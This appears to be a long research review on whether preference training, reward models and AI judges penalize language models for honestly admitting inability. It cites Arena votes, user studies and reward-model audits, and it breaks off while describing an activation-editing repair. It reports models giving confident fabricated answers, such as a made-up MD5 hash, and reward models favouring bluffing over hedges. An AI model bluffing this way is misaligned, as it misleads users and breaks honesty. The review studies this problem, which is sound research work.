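# Whether preference training penalizes honest admissions of inability

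## What counts as an admission of inability, and how preference training works

Preference training is one stage in turning a language model into a chatbot. The developer collects judgments about which of two replies is better, then adjusts the model to produce more replies like the preferred ones. The judgments come from people, from models trained on people's choices, or from other language models prompted to act as judges. Researchers have long suspected that if judges tend to prefer replies that look complete, the training may teach a model to produce such replies even when the honest one is "I don't know" or "I couldn't do it".

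Suppose a user asks a model that cannot run code for the MD5 hash of the word "gremlin". MD5 is a procedure that turns any text into a string of 32 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. The string looks random, and a model can produce the right one only by carrying out a long chain of arithmetic without a slip or by having seen it before. The hash of "hello" appears in countless programming tutorials. The hash of "gremlin" does not. OpenAI (2025) uses this prompt as an example in its Model Spec, the public document in which the company describes how its models should behave. Four replies cover most of what a model might do:

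- A confident wrong answer: "5d41402abc4b2a76b9719d911017c592", with nothing added. (This is the real hash of "hello".)
- A hedged wrong answer: the same string after the words "I believe it's".
- A plain "I don't know".
- A partial answer that names what is missing: MD5 hashes have 32 characters, the model cannot compute this one without running code, and the md5 command on the user's own computer will do it.

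OpenAI grades both wrong strings as violations and calls the one given without a qualification worse. It approves a reply in which the assistant admits doubt and points the user to the md5 command.

### Admissions, hedges and refusals

An admission of inability is a statement that the model does not know the answer, cannot do the task, or tried and failed. The model may lack knowledge, such as the name of a village schoolteacher in 1911. It may lack access or a capability, as with the hash, or with another of OpenAI's examples, a photograph of a pill bottle that is too blurry to read. Or it may have tried and failed, as when it works through two approaches to a competition mathematics problem and reports that neither led to a solution.

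How easily a rater can check an admission of inability depends on the reason for it. If a model says a photograph is too blurry, the rater can look at the photograph. If the model tried and failed, the rater can inspect the attempt. But if the model says "I don't know", the rater can't see what it knows, and so can't tell whether the answer is honest or lazy.

A hedge is an answer given with words of doubt. OpenAI's Model Spec separates hedges from admissions by whether the model has a leading guess. If the model has none, the Spec suggests phrases such as "I don't know" or "I was unable to solve"; if it has a guess that may well be wrong, the Spec suggests "I think" or "It might be". Both kinds of reply can start with the same words. "I'm not sure" on its own is an admission, while "I'm not sure, but I think it's Lima" is a hedge, so a researcher who searches transcripts for "I'm not sure"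 will count them together. Abstention is narrower than either and means that the model gives no answer to a question because it does not know or is not sure. In the partial reply about the hash, the model abstains from giving the string itself but still gives the user something to work with.

Refusals cause more confusion, because "I can't help with that" may describe a limit or a rule. A technical refusal cites a limit of knowledge, access or capability, while an ethical refusal cites harm, illegality or impropriety. Research on votes at Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors choose between two models' replies, uses much the same division. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides refusals more finely. It first records whether a reply complied fully, partly or not at all, then sorts the replies that did not comply by the reason given: none, a claimed lack of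 capacity, the developer's policy, or ethics. Its capacity group is wider than technical refusal as defined here, because it includes replies that cite a lack of feelings, a body or personhood.

The replies proved easy to sort consistently. Two of the researchers independently coded 100 replies and agreed on both compliance and the reason in every case. A language model then matched the final human label for the reason in 72 of 77 cases. But Li and colleagues gave their 16 models only harmful requests, and most of the models justified their refusals mainly on ethical grounds. The study therefore doesn't measure how models reply to harmless questions they can't answer.

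Even a correctly classified "I don't know" may be untrue. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI directs models to answer as if they did not know when a direct answer would reveal confidential or hazardous information. If a user seeks confirmation of a chemical-weapon recipe, one approved reply is that the model is not aware of any such application. OpenAI calls this a lie of omission, and it is an ethical refusal worded as an admission of inability.

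### From comparisons to a trained model

A chatbot begins as a base model, which the developer has trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Given a question about a hash, a base model may continue with an answer, or with three more questions, as in a quiz. The developer corrects this with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the base model to reproduce good replies to prompts, written by people or by a stronger model. If ten thousand of those replies are fluent answers and none is "I don't know", the training has included no example of how to respond to a question the model can't answer.

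The developer then samples two replies to the same prompt and asks a rater to choose the better one. The two replies, with a label marking the rater's choice, form a preference pair. The label alone doesn't show why the rater chose that reply or whether the rater checked any facts.

Raters cannot keep up with the number of replies that further training consumes, so the developer trains a substitute for them, a reward model. This is a network, usually a modified language model, that takes in a prompt and a reply and produces one number. The standard training rule uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies to the same prompt, then

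P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a one-point lead gives 73 percent, and a three-point lead gives about 95 percent. Training adjusts the network until the formula assigns high probability to the choices raters made. If raters compare the fabricated hash with "I don't know" and pick the hash three times in four, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1 points in favour of the hash.

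Only the difference between the scores of two replies to the same prompt has meaning. Adding ten points to every reply's score would not change the reward model's predictions about which one raters prefer. So no particular score means "honest" or "good enough", and an admission's score depends on the replies it was compared with in the training data. "I don't know" may score poorly because it was mostly compared with excellent answers, or because raters disliked it.

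In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score if the language model drifts too far from its fine-tuned starting point, because a reward model's scores become unreliable on text unlike its training data. The balance between score and penalty determines how much less likely a low-scoring reply becomes. This process doesn't require a person to read the replies. If the reward model learned from trivia questions to give "I don't know" a low score, that could therefore affect replies about drug doses that no rater ever saw.

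Direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the separate reward model. The developer trains the language model on the preference pairs themselves. The Bradley-Terry formula stays, with a new quantity in the place of the score:

r(A) = β × log(probability of A under the model in training / probability of A under the starting model)

The constant β controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. To fit the labels, the model has to raise the probability of each winner relative to the loser, with both measured against their starting probabilities. An admission that keeps losing its pairs therefore also becomes less likely relative to the responses that beat it, though here there is no separate reward model that could score it wrongly.

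Either method can take its labels from an AI judge, a language model prompted to compare or grade responses in place of a person. AI judges are cheap, and a developer can instruct them to rate an honest admission above an invented answer, but whether they follow that instruction has to be tested. A judge that cannot compute the hash of "gremlin" is also no better at recognizing a fake hash than a person without a computer.

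Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program, rather than raters' opinions, to score answers. The developer picks tasks whose answers the program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests, and commonly gives one point for a correct answer and zero otherwise. Under that rule, "I don't know" gets the same score as a wrong answer, while a guess with any chance of being right scores above zero on average. Any pressure against admissions therefore comes from the scoring rule, not raters' preferences. Developers now often train one model with several of these methods in turn, so bluffing by a finished chatbot is weak evidence against any one of them.

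### What "penalize" can mean

An admission is penalized when it loses comparisons or receives low scores. Sometimes it should be. If one model uses a code tool to return the correct hash of "gremlin" and another replies that it doesn't know, the rater should choose the hash because it is what the user wanted. Ranking the two responses equally would teach models not to try to find the answer.

The problem is different when a rater knows an answer is wrong and still prefers it to the admission. The rater might have run the md5 command and seen that the string did not match, but preferred the answer because it seemed to show effort or because the instructions put helpfulness first. In that case the preference itself is at fault, and the developer can try to correct it with better instructions or different raters.

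Or the rater mistakes the wrong answer for a correct one. The string in the example is a real MD5 hash with the proper length and characters, and only someone who runs the command will find that it belongs to another word. Even a rater who cares a great deal about honesty will vote for it. Lecturing the rater about honesty would not help, because what the rater lacks is a computer and two more minutes to check the answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a related problem, in which a model takes a shortcut and the final output still looks correct.

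Most studies do not tell these cases apart. Doing so requires knowing both whether the rival answer was correct and what the rater believed about it, and preference datasets seldom record either. Without that information, raters can seem to penalize honesty even when they usually prefer it to a wrong answer. Suppose raters make 100 comparisons between an admission and an answer, and half the answers are correct. If the admission loses to all 50 correct answers and to 20 of the 50 wrong ones, it loses 70% of the comparisons overall, but raters prefer it to a wrong answer 60% of the time. Some of the 20 losses to wrong answers may also come from raters who believed those answers were correct.

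### A published standard for graders

Calling a preference faulty assumes some standard of what a grader ought to prefer. OpenAI published one in the October 2025 Model Spec, in a section on expressing uncertainty. From best to worst, the order is:

1. a confident right answer
2. a right answer with a hedge
3. no answer
4. a wrong answer with a hedge
5. a confident wrong answer

By this standard, an admission of inability should rank below any correct answer and above any wrong one. Hedging lowers an answer's rank when the answer is right and raises it when the answer is wrong. OpenAI adds that this ranking is no reason to hide doubt, and that a model should use reasoning and tools to make sure its confidence is justified.

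OpenAI has revised the document since. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and removed outdated guidance for models that predate step-by-step reasoning. The current version dates from October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI describes it as a reorganization around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that value as truthfulness about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. That comparison covers the whole document and does not establish that the five-step order survives word for word, so the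 order is best read as OpenAI's published position of October 2025. The order is also not a reliable description of what the models do, because OpenAI concedes that they "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

The graded examples in the 2025 text are less tidy than the order.

| Prompt | Reply | OpenAI's grade |
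|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics problem | Two failed approaches, then an admission that the model could not solve it | Minor issues |
| Competition mathematics problem | A flawed solution with its doubtful assumption pointed out | Minor issues |
| Competition mathematics problem | A confident wrong solution | Violation |
| Competition mathematics problem | A statement that the question is too hard, with no attempt | Violation |
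| Blurry photograph of a pill bottle | A remark that the label is unreadable, and a request for the drug's name | Compliant |
| Blurry photograph of a pill bottle | A flat statement that the model can't answer | Violation |
| Blurry photograph of a pill bottle | A guess that the pills look like ibuprofen | Violation |

An admission after an honest attempt gets the same grade as a hedged error, although the order places it higher. An admission without an attempt falls into the same class as a confident mistake, because the model has not tried to do what the user asked. A grader who followed the examples would therefore mark down many admissions, with good reason. The admissions that OpenAI rewards explain what is missing and offer a next step.

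The order also places abstaining above a wrong answer without any measure of how much worse the wrong answer is. A trainer needs that figure to set the abstention threshold, which is the probability of being right below which abstaining earns more reward than answering. If a right answer earns one point and abstaining earns zero, the threshold is 50% when a wrong answer loses one point and 90% when it loses nine.

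The order works only if the grader knows which answers are right. A conscientious rater who wrongly believes that "hello" and "gremlin" have the same hash will rank the fabricated string first, two places above "I don't know".

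## How human raters and users judge admissions

### Votes at Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena seldom vote for a reply in which a model says it can't do what they asked. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) measured how often they do, starting with 57,477 pairs of replies for which a visitor had picked a winner or declared a tie. Pasch kept only the 49,938 pairs from conversations that ended after one exchange, so that each vote concerned a single prompt and two replies.

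Pasch sorted the replies into five types. A normal reply answers the request. In a technical refusal, the model names a limit and does not attempt the task, as when it is asked for the current gold price and replies only that it has no real-time data. In a technical disclaimer, the model names such a limit but attempts the task anyway, as when it says it can't be sure of Real Madrid's lineup for the weekend but offers a likely one. Ethical refusals and ethical disclaimers differ in the same way, but the reasons given are ethical. If a reply gave both kinds of reason, Pasch counted it as ethical. Pasch counted a reply that left the task undone as a refusal even if it explained itself or suggested another route. The reply that OpenAI approves for the "gremlin" hash, which points to the md5 command, would therefore count as a technical refusal.

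Pasch trained a program to sort the replies because 100,000 were too many to sort by hand. A search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" found about 6,700 pairs of replies, and Pasch labelled both replies in 1,750 of them. Pasch used these 3,500 labels to train and test RoBERTa-Large, a small language model that researchers often use for sorting text. It identified the correct type for 88% of the labelled replies held back for testing.

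| Type of reply | Share of replies | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

The many ties make the refusals look worse than they are. For example, two models asked for the gold price may both decline, which gives the visitor little reason to prefer either. Excluding ties, a technical refusal wins about 26% of the votes and a technical disclaimer 43%, compared with 52% for a normal reply, so refusals still do much worse and disclaimers moderately worse.

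Some of the gap may arise because weak models refuse more often. Pasch's regression adjusted for which two models were competing, the length of the replies and how closely each reply matched the topic of the prompt. A technical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by 21 percentage points, a technical disclaimer by 10 and an ethical refusal by 37. Technical refusals that stayed closer to the user's topic did somewhat better. Longer ones did not, although length helped ethical refusals a good deal.

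Errors by the sorting program probably make the penalty look smaller than it is. Normal replies outnumber technical refusals 27 to 1, so even a low error rate would put many normal replies among the refusals. Because normal replies win more often, these errors would raise the measured win rate for refusals.

The larger gap in the evidence is that Pasch had no record of whether the winning answers were correct. If 13% of the rival answers were wrong, a rater who followed OpenAI's order exactly would also give refusals a 13% win rate. The share of wrong answers is probably higher than 13% on prompts that one model declined, but Pasch's data can't confirm this. Pasch also didn't know whether the refusals were honest, and a model should lose if it says it can't translate a sentence into Welsh when it can.

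In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) studied votes from 10,000 English Arena conversations held in the summer of 2024. They had an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge which reply in each pair showed more of a given trait, then checked how often the visitor had picked that reply. They gave each trait a "strength" score from −1 to 1, calculated by multiplying how far the votes agreed with the trait beyond chance by the share of pairs in which the replies differed on it. Refusing scored −0.05, and so did acknowledging limitations or uncertainty. Making confident statements scored +0.10, nearly as much as being factually correct, at +0.11.

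A strength of −0.05 can reflect a strong preference in a few pairs or a weak one in many. It would result if the replies differed in candour in a tenth of the pairs and the more candid reply won a quarter of those, or if they differed in half the pairs and the more candid reply won 45% of those. The trait also covers both limits and uncertainty, so admissions and hedges share one score. Findeis and colleagues add that these are correlations. Confident replies may do well partly because models state correct answers more firmly.

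*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that refusal did not strongly separate the preferred replies from the rejected ones, so its data show no clear penalty for refusing. But raters may reward refusals of harmful requests and punish refusals of harmless ones, and these effects can cancel out in an average. The finding is therefore weak evidence for or against a penalty on admissions of inability.

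### A wrong answer or "I'm unable to answer"

For *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) prepared every reply in advance, so they knew which answers were wrong. They chose 36 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write a correct and an incorrect answer to each. The third version was a refusal, "I'm unable to answer that question." Each of 599 participants in the United States read 18 questions, saw one version of the reply to each, and rated their satisfaction with it from 1 to 5. One group saw no refusals. The other groups saw two or four, with or without a reason.

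All four groups that saw refusals rated correct answers highest, wrong answers second and refusals lowest. OpenAI's order would have put refusals between correct and wrong answers. An unexplained refusal averaged about 1.2, close to the bottom of the scale. In the group without refusals, the average reply scored 3.38, and correct answers scored about 0.75 higher than wrong ones, which puts a wrong answer near 3.0. An unexplained refusal therefore scored about 1.8 points below a wrong answer, more than twice the gap between correct and wrong answers.

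Participants only partly recognized that the wrong answers were wrong. In every group, they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the correct ones, and Nahar and colleagues stress that the wrong answers still satisfied people more than refusals did. But the average accuracy rating, over right and wrong answers together, was 3.50 out of 5. Participants trusted the wrong answers less, which doesn't mean they recognized them as false. Presumably some were fooled while others saw the error and still preferred having an answer, but the averages don't show how many people were in each group.

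The study's design also favoured answers over admissions. Participants had not asked the questions themselves and lost nothing by believing a falsehood. They rated replies one at a time, so they never had to choose between a wrong answer and an admission. They were asked "How satisfied are you with the AI's answer?", and a reply without an answer can hardly score well on that question. They might have ranked the same replies differently if asked which one a careful assistant should give. Even so, the study is much better evidence than the Arena votes, because the researchers knew which answers were false.

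Giving a reason for a refusal raised satisfaction when refusals were rare. Some participants saw the refusal followed by "as I couldn't find sufficient relevant information" or "as I found conflicting information". When two of 18 replies were refusals, adding a reason raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91. When four were refusals, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference small enough to be chance. Even at 1.91, an explained refusal scored more than a point below a wrong answer.

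Nahar and colleagues also tested whether sometimes declining to answer makes a model's other answers more credible, as occasionally saying "I don't know" might do for a person. Participants rated those answers no more accurate than the answers of a model that always answered. The refusals did not lower the ratings of those answers either. Average satisfaction was 3.21 in the group that saw two explained refusals and 3.38 in the group that saw none, and two refusals scored at 1.91 among 18 responses would produce almost exactly that difference.

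How much people disliked uncertainty made almost no difference to the gap in their satisfaction between answers and refusals. The researchers measured this trait, the need for cognitive closure, with items such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain." But people with high scores rated refusing systems worse overall at the end of the session, and they distinguished less sharply between right and wrong answers.

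Participants in other experiments on wording also disliked bare refusals. Nahar and colleagues cite work by Wester and colleagues, whose participants found brief denials more frustrating, and less useful and relevant, than informative ones. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of responding to requests that might be harmful, with 480 participants. People liked full compliance best, followed by "partial compliance", a vague and general reply that never mentions refusing. Partial compliance cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

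That finding concerns ethical refusals and would be a bad guide for admissions of inability. A vague reply to a dangerous request keeps harmful content from the user, but when the model can't answer a question, being vague hides that fact.

### Hedges in preference data

Pasch's findings on technical disclaimers suggest that hedges are penalized less than refusals, and the penalty looks even smaller in training data. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) questioned nine GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models and collected 105 expressions of doubt ("weakeners") and 76 expressions of certainty ("strengtheners"). They then searched for both in four public sets of preference pairs. Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones.

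Raters didn't favor expressions of certainty either. Strengtheners were slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in preferred ones (2.72%). If anything, raters preferred plain statements with no comment on their reliability.

The effect is very small. Texts containing a weakener were chosen about 47% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of roughly 0.12 points in the Bradley-Terry formula. Even this gap may reflect a preference for accuracy rather than a dislike of doubt. When Zhou and colleagues gave the nine models exam questions, answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time and those with weakeners only 32%. If hedged texts in the preference data were also wrong more often, raters who cared only about accuracy would have rejected more of them. One of the four preference datasets is synthetic, so the 47% figure doesn't come from human votes alone. The list of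 weakeners also includes both "I don't know" and "I'm not sure", so the figure doesn't separate admissions from hedges.

The same researchers tested a reward model that OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, had trained on these datasets. On average it scored plain statements 4.03, statements with strengtheners 0.82 and statements with weakeners −1.86, a gap of almost 5.9 points between plain and weakened text. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater with those scores would choose the weakened text about 0.3% of the time, whereas the labels in the training data favoured it 47% of the time. The reward model seems to have magnified a slight human bias fifty times.

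But the scored texts apparently contained no answers. Zhou and colleagues describe the test as a question, "What is the capital of X?", followed by a marker such as "I think it's" and no capital. The reward model also took more than three points off for expressions of certainty, which raters barely distinguished from plain text, so something besides doubt must have lowered its scores. Perhaps some fragments looked more broken than others. The scores are a reason to test reward models on complete hedged answers and complete admissions, but they don't show how a reward model would score either.

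Zhou and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training. In the GPT-3 family, the base model and the version with supervised fine-tuning produced more weakeners than strengtheners, while the version trained with RLHF produced more strengtheners than weakeners. The human votes don't fully explain this, since they didn't favor strengtheners over plain text.

### Doubt when something is at stake

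Zhou and colleagues ran a second set of experiments in which people had to act on the answers, unlike in a preference task. Participants played a trivia game about the capitals of obscure countries with help from an AI agent called Marvin. For each question, they decided whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later.

In the simplest version, 25 people saw only the opening of Marvin's reply. They relied on it 89% of the time when it contained a strengthener (such as "I'm certain it's"), 86% when it was plain, and 10% when it contained a weakener. People treated plain statements much like confident ones, so a model that guesses without saying so misleads them about as much as one that claims to be sure.

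Other groups of 25 played 50 rounds for points and learned after each round whether Marvin had been right. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored zero. When Marvin hedged its wrong answers and sounded sure of its right ones, participants made the correct choice 97% of the time. In another group, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. Participants relied on confident errors 73% of the time, and chose correctly in only 86% of the later rounds, even though Marvin's wording was accurate again. In a third group, Marvin needlessly hedged five right answers. Participants did worse at first, at 66%, but recovered to 98%.

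Only false confidence therefore did lasting harm, rather than excessive doubt, at least over 50 rounds. The groups were small, all the participants were in the United States, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth to exclude people who weren't trying. The game also paid nothing for answers that participants looked up, although in ordinary life people often ask a question just to get the answer.

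Whether the doubt is expressed in the first person may matter too. In an experiment that Sunnie Kim and colleagues published in 2024, people answered medical questions with the help of an AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often. Their own answers became more accurate because they accepted fewer of its errors. The impersonal "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

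In that experiment, hedging lowered users' trust in the system, which was useful because the system was sometimes wrong. A developer who measured only trust would conclude that hedging had failed. A hedged answer could also lose a preference vote while leaving the user better informed, and the vote would not measure that benefit.

### What raters notice

Refusals are easier to spot than factual errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), crowdworkers checked 900 texts for ten kinds of error, including refusal of a reasonable request and factual mistakes. Separate raters gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5, using their own standards. The crowdworkers' agreement was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, where 1 is perfect agreement.

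The researchers then calculated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusal lowered it most, much more than factual errors or misrepresentations of the material in the prompt. On their face, these results penalize declining to answer more heavily than being wrong.

The tasks, however, were summarizing a news article, writing a product description from a specification, and explaining how to do something. The prompt supplied the material for the first two, so a model that declines to summarize the article is rarely making an honest admission, and the raters were right to mark it down. The low weight on factual errors does carry over to harder questions, where an admission gains little by avoiding a wrong answer that raters would barely penalize.

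In a second experiment, hidden instructions told the models to write either as an authority or as someone cautious and unfamiliar with the topic. The researchers checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves and compared their findings with the crowdworkers'. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but they missed more in the assertive texts and fewer in the hesitant ones. The hesitant texts contained fewer errors than texts written without such instructions, partly because they were shorter and claimed less, yet crowdworkers thought they contained more.

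Assertiveness also correlated with higher overall scores (0.68). Hosking and colleagues caution that the influence could run either way, since people may find a good text assertive. The researchers supplied the expert labels themselves, knowing what they were testing. They also left refusals out of this comparison because the cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, so the result covers only the tone of actual answers. It explains how a confident wrong answer can beat a hedged right one even if no rater prefers falsehood, because a confident tone makes errors harder to see.

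### When raters disagree

Averages also hide people who would have preferred the admission. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual votes behind two large preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose public versions gave only one combined label per pair of replies. Annotators disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, even after the researchers set aside pairs with only slight preferences.

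Raters disagreed about two replies to the prompt "Three x 9 minus s3v3n EQ-uals ??". One reply stated that the expression could not be evaluated, while the other offered an interpretation. Most readers will see that the answer is 20, and a rater who does will vote for the attempt. A rater who takes the prompt for gibberish may prefer the reply that declined.

Zhang and colleagues sampled the response pairs that raters disagreed on and sorted them by the cause of the disagreement. Refusals over capability played a part in 4% of the sampled pairs from each dataset, and a choice between complying and refusing played a part in 5% from MultiPref and 4% from HelpSteer2. Length played a part in about 40%. Such disagreements over refusals do occur, but 4% is only a handful of pairs, so the samples are too small to show much about how often. The researchers also argue that most of the disagreement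 was not noise, because more than three-quarters of it involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt, on which two attentive people can differ.

Developers usually train on the majority's choice. If three out of four annotators prefer the attempt, the label marks the admission as the worse reply and omits the fourth vote. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained on such labels favoured one reply about as strongly when annotators had split as when they had agreed. Training on every individual vote did not fix this. When the researchers instead trained reward models to predict the spread of opinions as well as the average, the models identified the divided pairs somewhat better than chance.

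AI judges were similarly decisive and tended to favour compliance on pairs that divided raters. In one test, replies that clearly stated an inability to comply won 22% of the comparisons and lost 71%. The prompts came from a dataset about harmful requests, though, so most of these replies were probably ethical refusals worded as inability.

### Instructions, time and expertise

The instructions given to labelers may affect how often a model hedges. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT and one of the first widely used models trained with RLHF. The model sometimes hedged on simple questions, saying that there was no single answer when there plainly was one. The researchers had told labelers to reward epistemic humility, meaning candour about the limits of one's knowledge,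 and they suspected that the reward model may have learned to favour hedging as a result.

If Ouyang and colleagues were right, instructions to labelers can turn a slight penalty on hedges into a reward. But they only suspected this, and did not train a second model on votes from labelers without that instruction. Other parts of the training could have caused the hedging. Their remark also covers only hedges, and labelers who reward "there are several views on this" might still reject "I don't know".

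The rest of the instructions differed between training and evaluation. While labelers were producing the training data, the researchers had them put helpfulness first. For the final evaluations, labelers had to judge whether an output was helpful, truthful and harmless, and written guidelines explained how to trade these qualities against one another. "Truthful" meant that the output contained accurate information and did not mislead the user. An admission of inability can be truthful without being what most people would call helpful, so its rank depends heavily on which quality a labeler puts first.

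Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. They argue that many people have no settled preference and form one on the spot, influenced by wording and time pressure. In their analysis of two datasets, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They expect this problem mainly in value-laden judgments and think votes are more stable when one reply is clearly better. Votes between an admission of inability and a checkable wrong answer could be similarly stable, but only if the rater has checked the answer.

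Giving raters time to check answers should therefore help most when a wrong answer has fooled them, and less when they suspect the error but like the answer anyway. Nahar and colleagues' participants were somewhat suspicious of the wrong answers but still rated them far above refusals, which suggests that checking would shrink the penalty for admitting inability but might not reverse it. None of these studies compared votes on a plain "I don't know" between raters who were given the means to check an answer and raters who were not.

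Expertise has shown a modest effect on raters' preferences so far. Findeis and colleagues compared expert and non-expert votes in MultiPref, where two of each judged every pair. Experts favoured the same traits less strongly. Their preference for longer replies, for example, had a strength of 0.30 to 0.32, against 0.37 for non-experts. The published comparison covers the traits on which the annotators differed most, and acknowledging limits is not among them, so the experts' view of admissions remains unknown. Hosking and colleagues recommend a selected pool of annotators with training and incentives for accuracy. In Marvin's game, points for accuracy were enough to make people heed expressions of doubt. The game did not test whether the same incentive would make raters vote for an admission, because players chose how far to trust an answer and never had to choose between an answer and none.

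## How reward models and AI judges score admissions

Reward models are easier to test than people. They give the same reply the same score every time, and a researcher can have them score thousands of replies that differ only in the feature under study. To measure the effect of doubt, an auditor takes a question with a known answer, such as the capital of Peru, and writes four replies:

- "The answer is Lima."
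- "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Lima."
- "The answer is Cusco."
- "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Cusco."

The two Lima replies give the same answer to the same question, so any difference between their scores comes from the seven words of doubt. Comparing the two Cusco replies shows the effect of those words on a wrong answer. Comparing the hedged "Lima" with the plain "Cusco" shows whether doubt lowers a score more than a factual error does. The auditor also knows which answers are right, which Pasch did not know for the Arena votes.

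Most audits leave out a fifth reply, "I don't know", so they measure how graders treat hedges but not admissions of inability.

### Hedged answers

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran this audit on five reward models. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and share a training method but start from different language models. One is from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and one is an older model from OpenAssistant. When the paper was written, the Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 led the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models.

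They drew about 27,000 test questions from four datasets: PlausibleQA (factual questions with tempting wrong answers), BIG-bench (a mixture of reasoning tasks), GSM8K-MC (school mathematics) and MMLU (57 academic subjects). The ranking they took as correct was

r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I)

where r is the score, C a correct answer, I an incorrect one, and U the added words of doubt. This is OpenAI's published order with "no answer" taken out. Fein and colleagues apply it to reward models that are capable at the task, because a grader that can't tell Lima from Cusco has no way to follow it.

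All five models favoured direct wrong answers over hedged wrong ones. The table gives the range over the four datasets and the results after the researchers applied a fix.

| Reward model | Hedged error beat direct error | After repair | Accuracy lost by hedging the right answer | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 1–10% | 47–76% | 27.1 points | 0.8 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 3–24% | 60–70% | 23.1 points | 1.8 |
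| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 2–10% | 50–83% | 30.6 points | −1.5 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 6–63% | 57–80% | 22.6 points | 0.5 |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 27–39% | 44–49% | 9.4 points | −3.6 |

The direct error beat the hedged error more than half the time in 19 of the 20 model-dataset combinations. The exception was the AllenAI model on PlausibleQA, where the hedged error won 63% of the time.

Hedging also made right answers more likely to lose to wrong ones. When only the right answer carried a hedge, the share of pairs in which it outscored the wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. If each dataset counts equally in the published averages, the share fell from about 66% to about 44%, below the 50% expected by chance. In 15 of the 20 combinations, an unhedged wrong answer beat a hedged right one more than half the time.

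A reward model's preference for plain answers over hedged ones might be justified if it appeared only when the model could identify the right answer. Fein and colleagues tested this by separating the questions on which a model had ranked the plain answers correctly from the rest. The Llama-based Skywork model scored the plain right answer above the hedged one in 93–100% of cases where it had ranked the plain answers correctly, and in 87–100% of cases where it had not.

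Length could be another explanation, since hedging makes a reply longer and the newer reward models give lower scores to long replies. In a separate test on school mathematics, the researchers had a language model lengthen correct solutions from about 171 words to 477. This lowered the accuracy of the three Skywork models by 8 to 14 points, whereas adding seven words of doubt lowered it by 23 to 31. The two tests used different questions, but length can hardly explain the whole effect in those models. The audit used only one expression of doubt, and "probably" might lower accuracy less than "I'm not entirely sure".

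The OpenAssistant model had the smallest penalty. In Zhou and colleagues' test of unfinished sentences, the same project's reward model deducted almost six points for doubt. The effect is much weaker with complete answers, although the OpenAssistant model's accuracy on these tasks was also close to chance, so it had little to lose.

### Taking the hedge out of the score

Fein and colleagues repaired the reward models without retraining them. A reward model turns each reply into a long list of numbers, called activations, and its last step computes the score from them. They found the part of the activations that encodes hedging and removed it.

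1. Take several hundred questions and write each answer twice, once plainly and once with the hedge.
2. Run both versions through the reward model and record the activations just before the last step.
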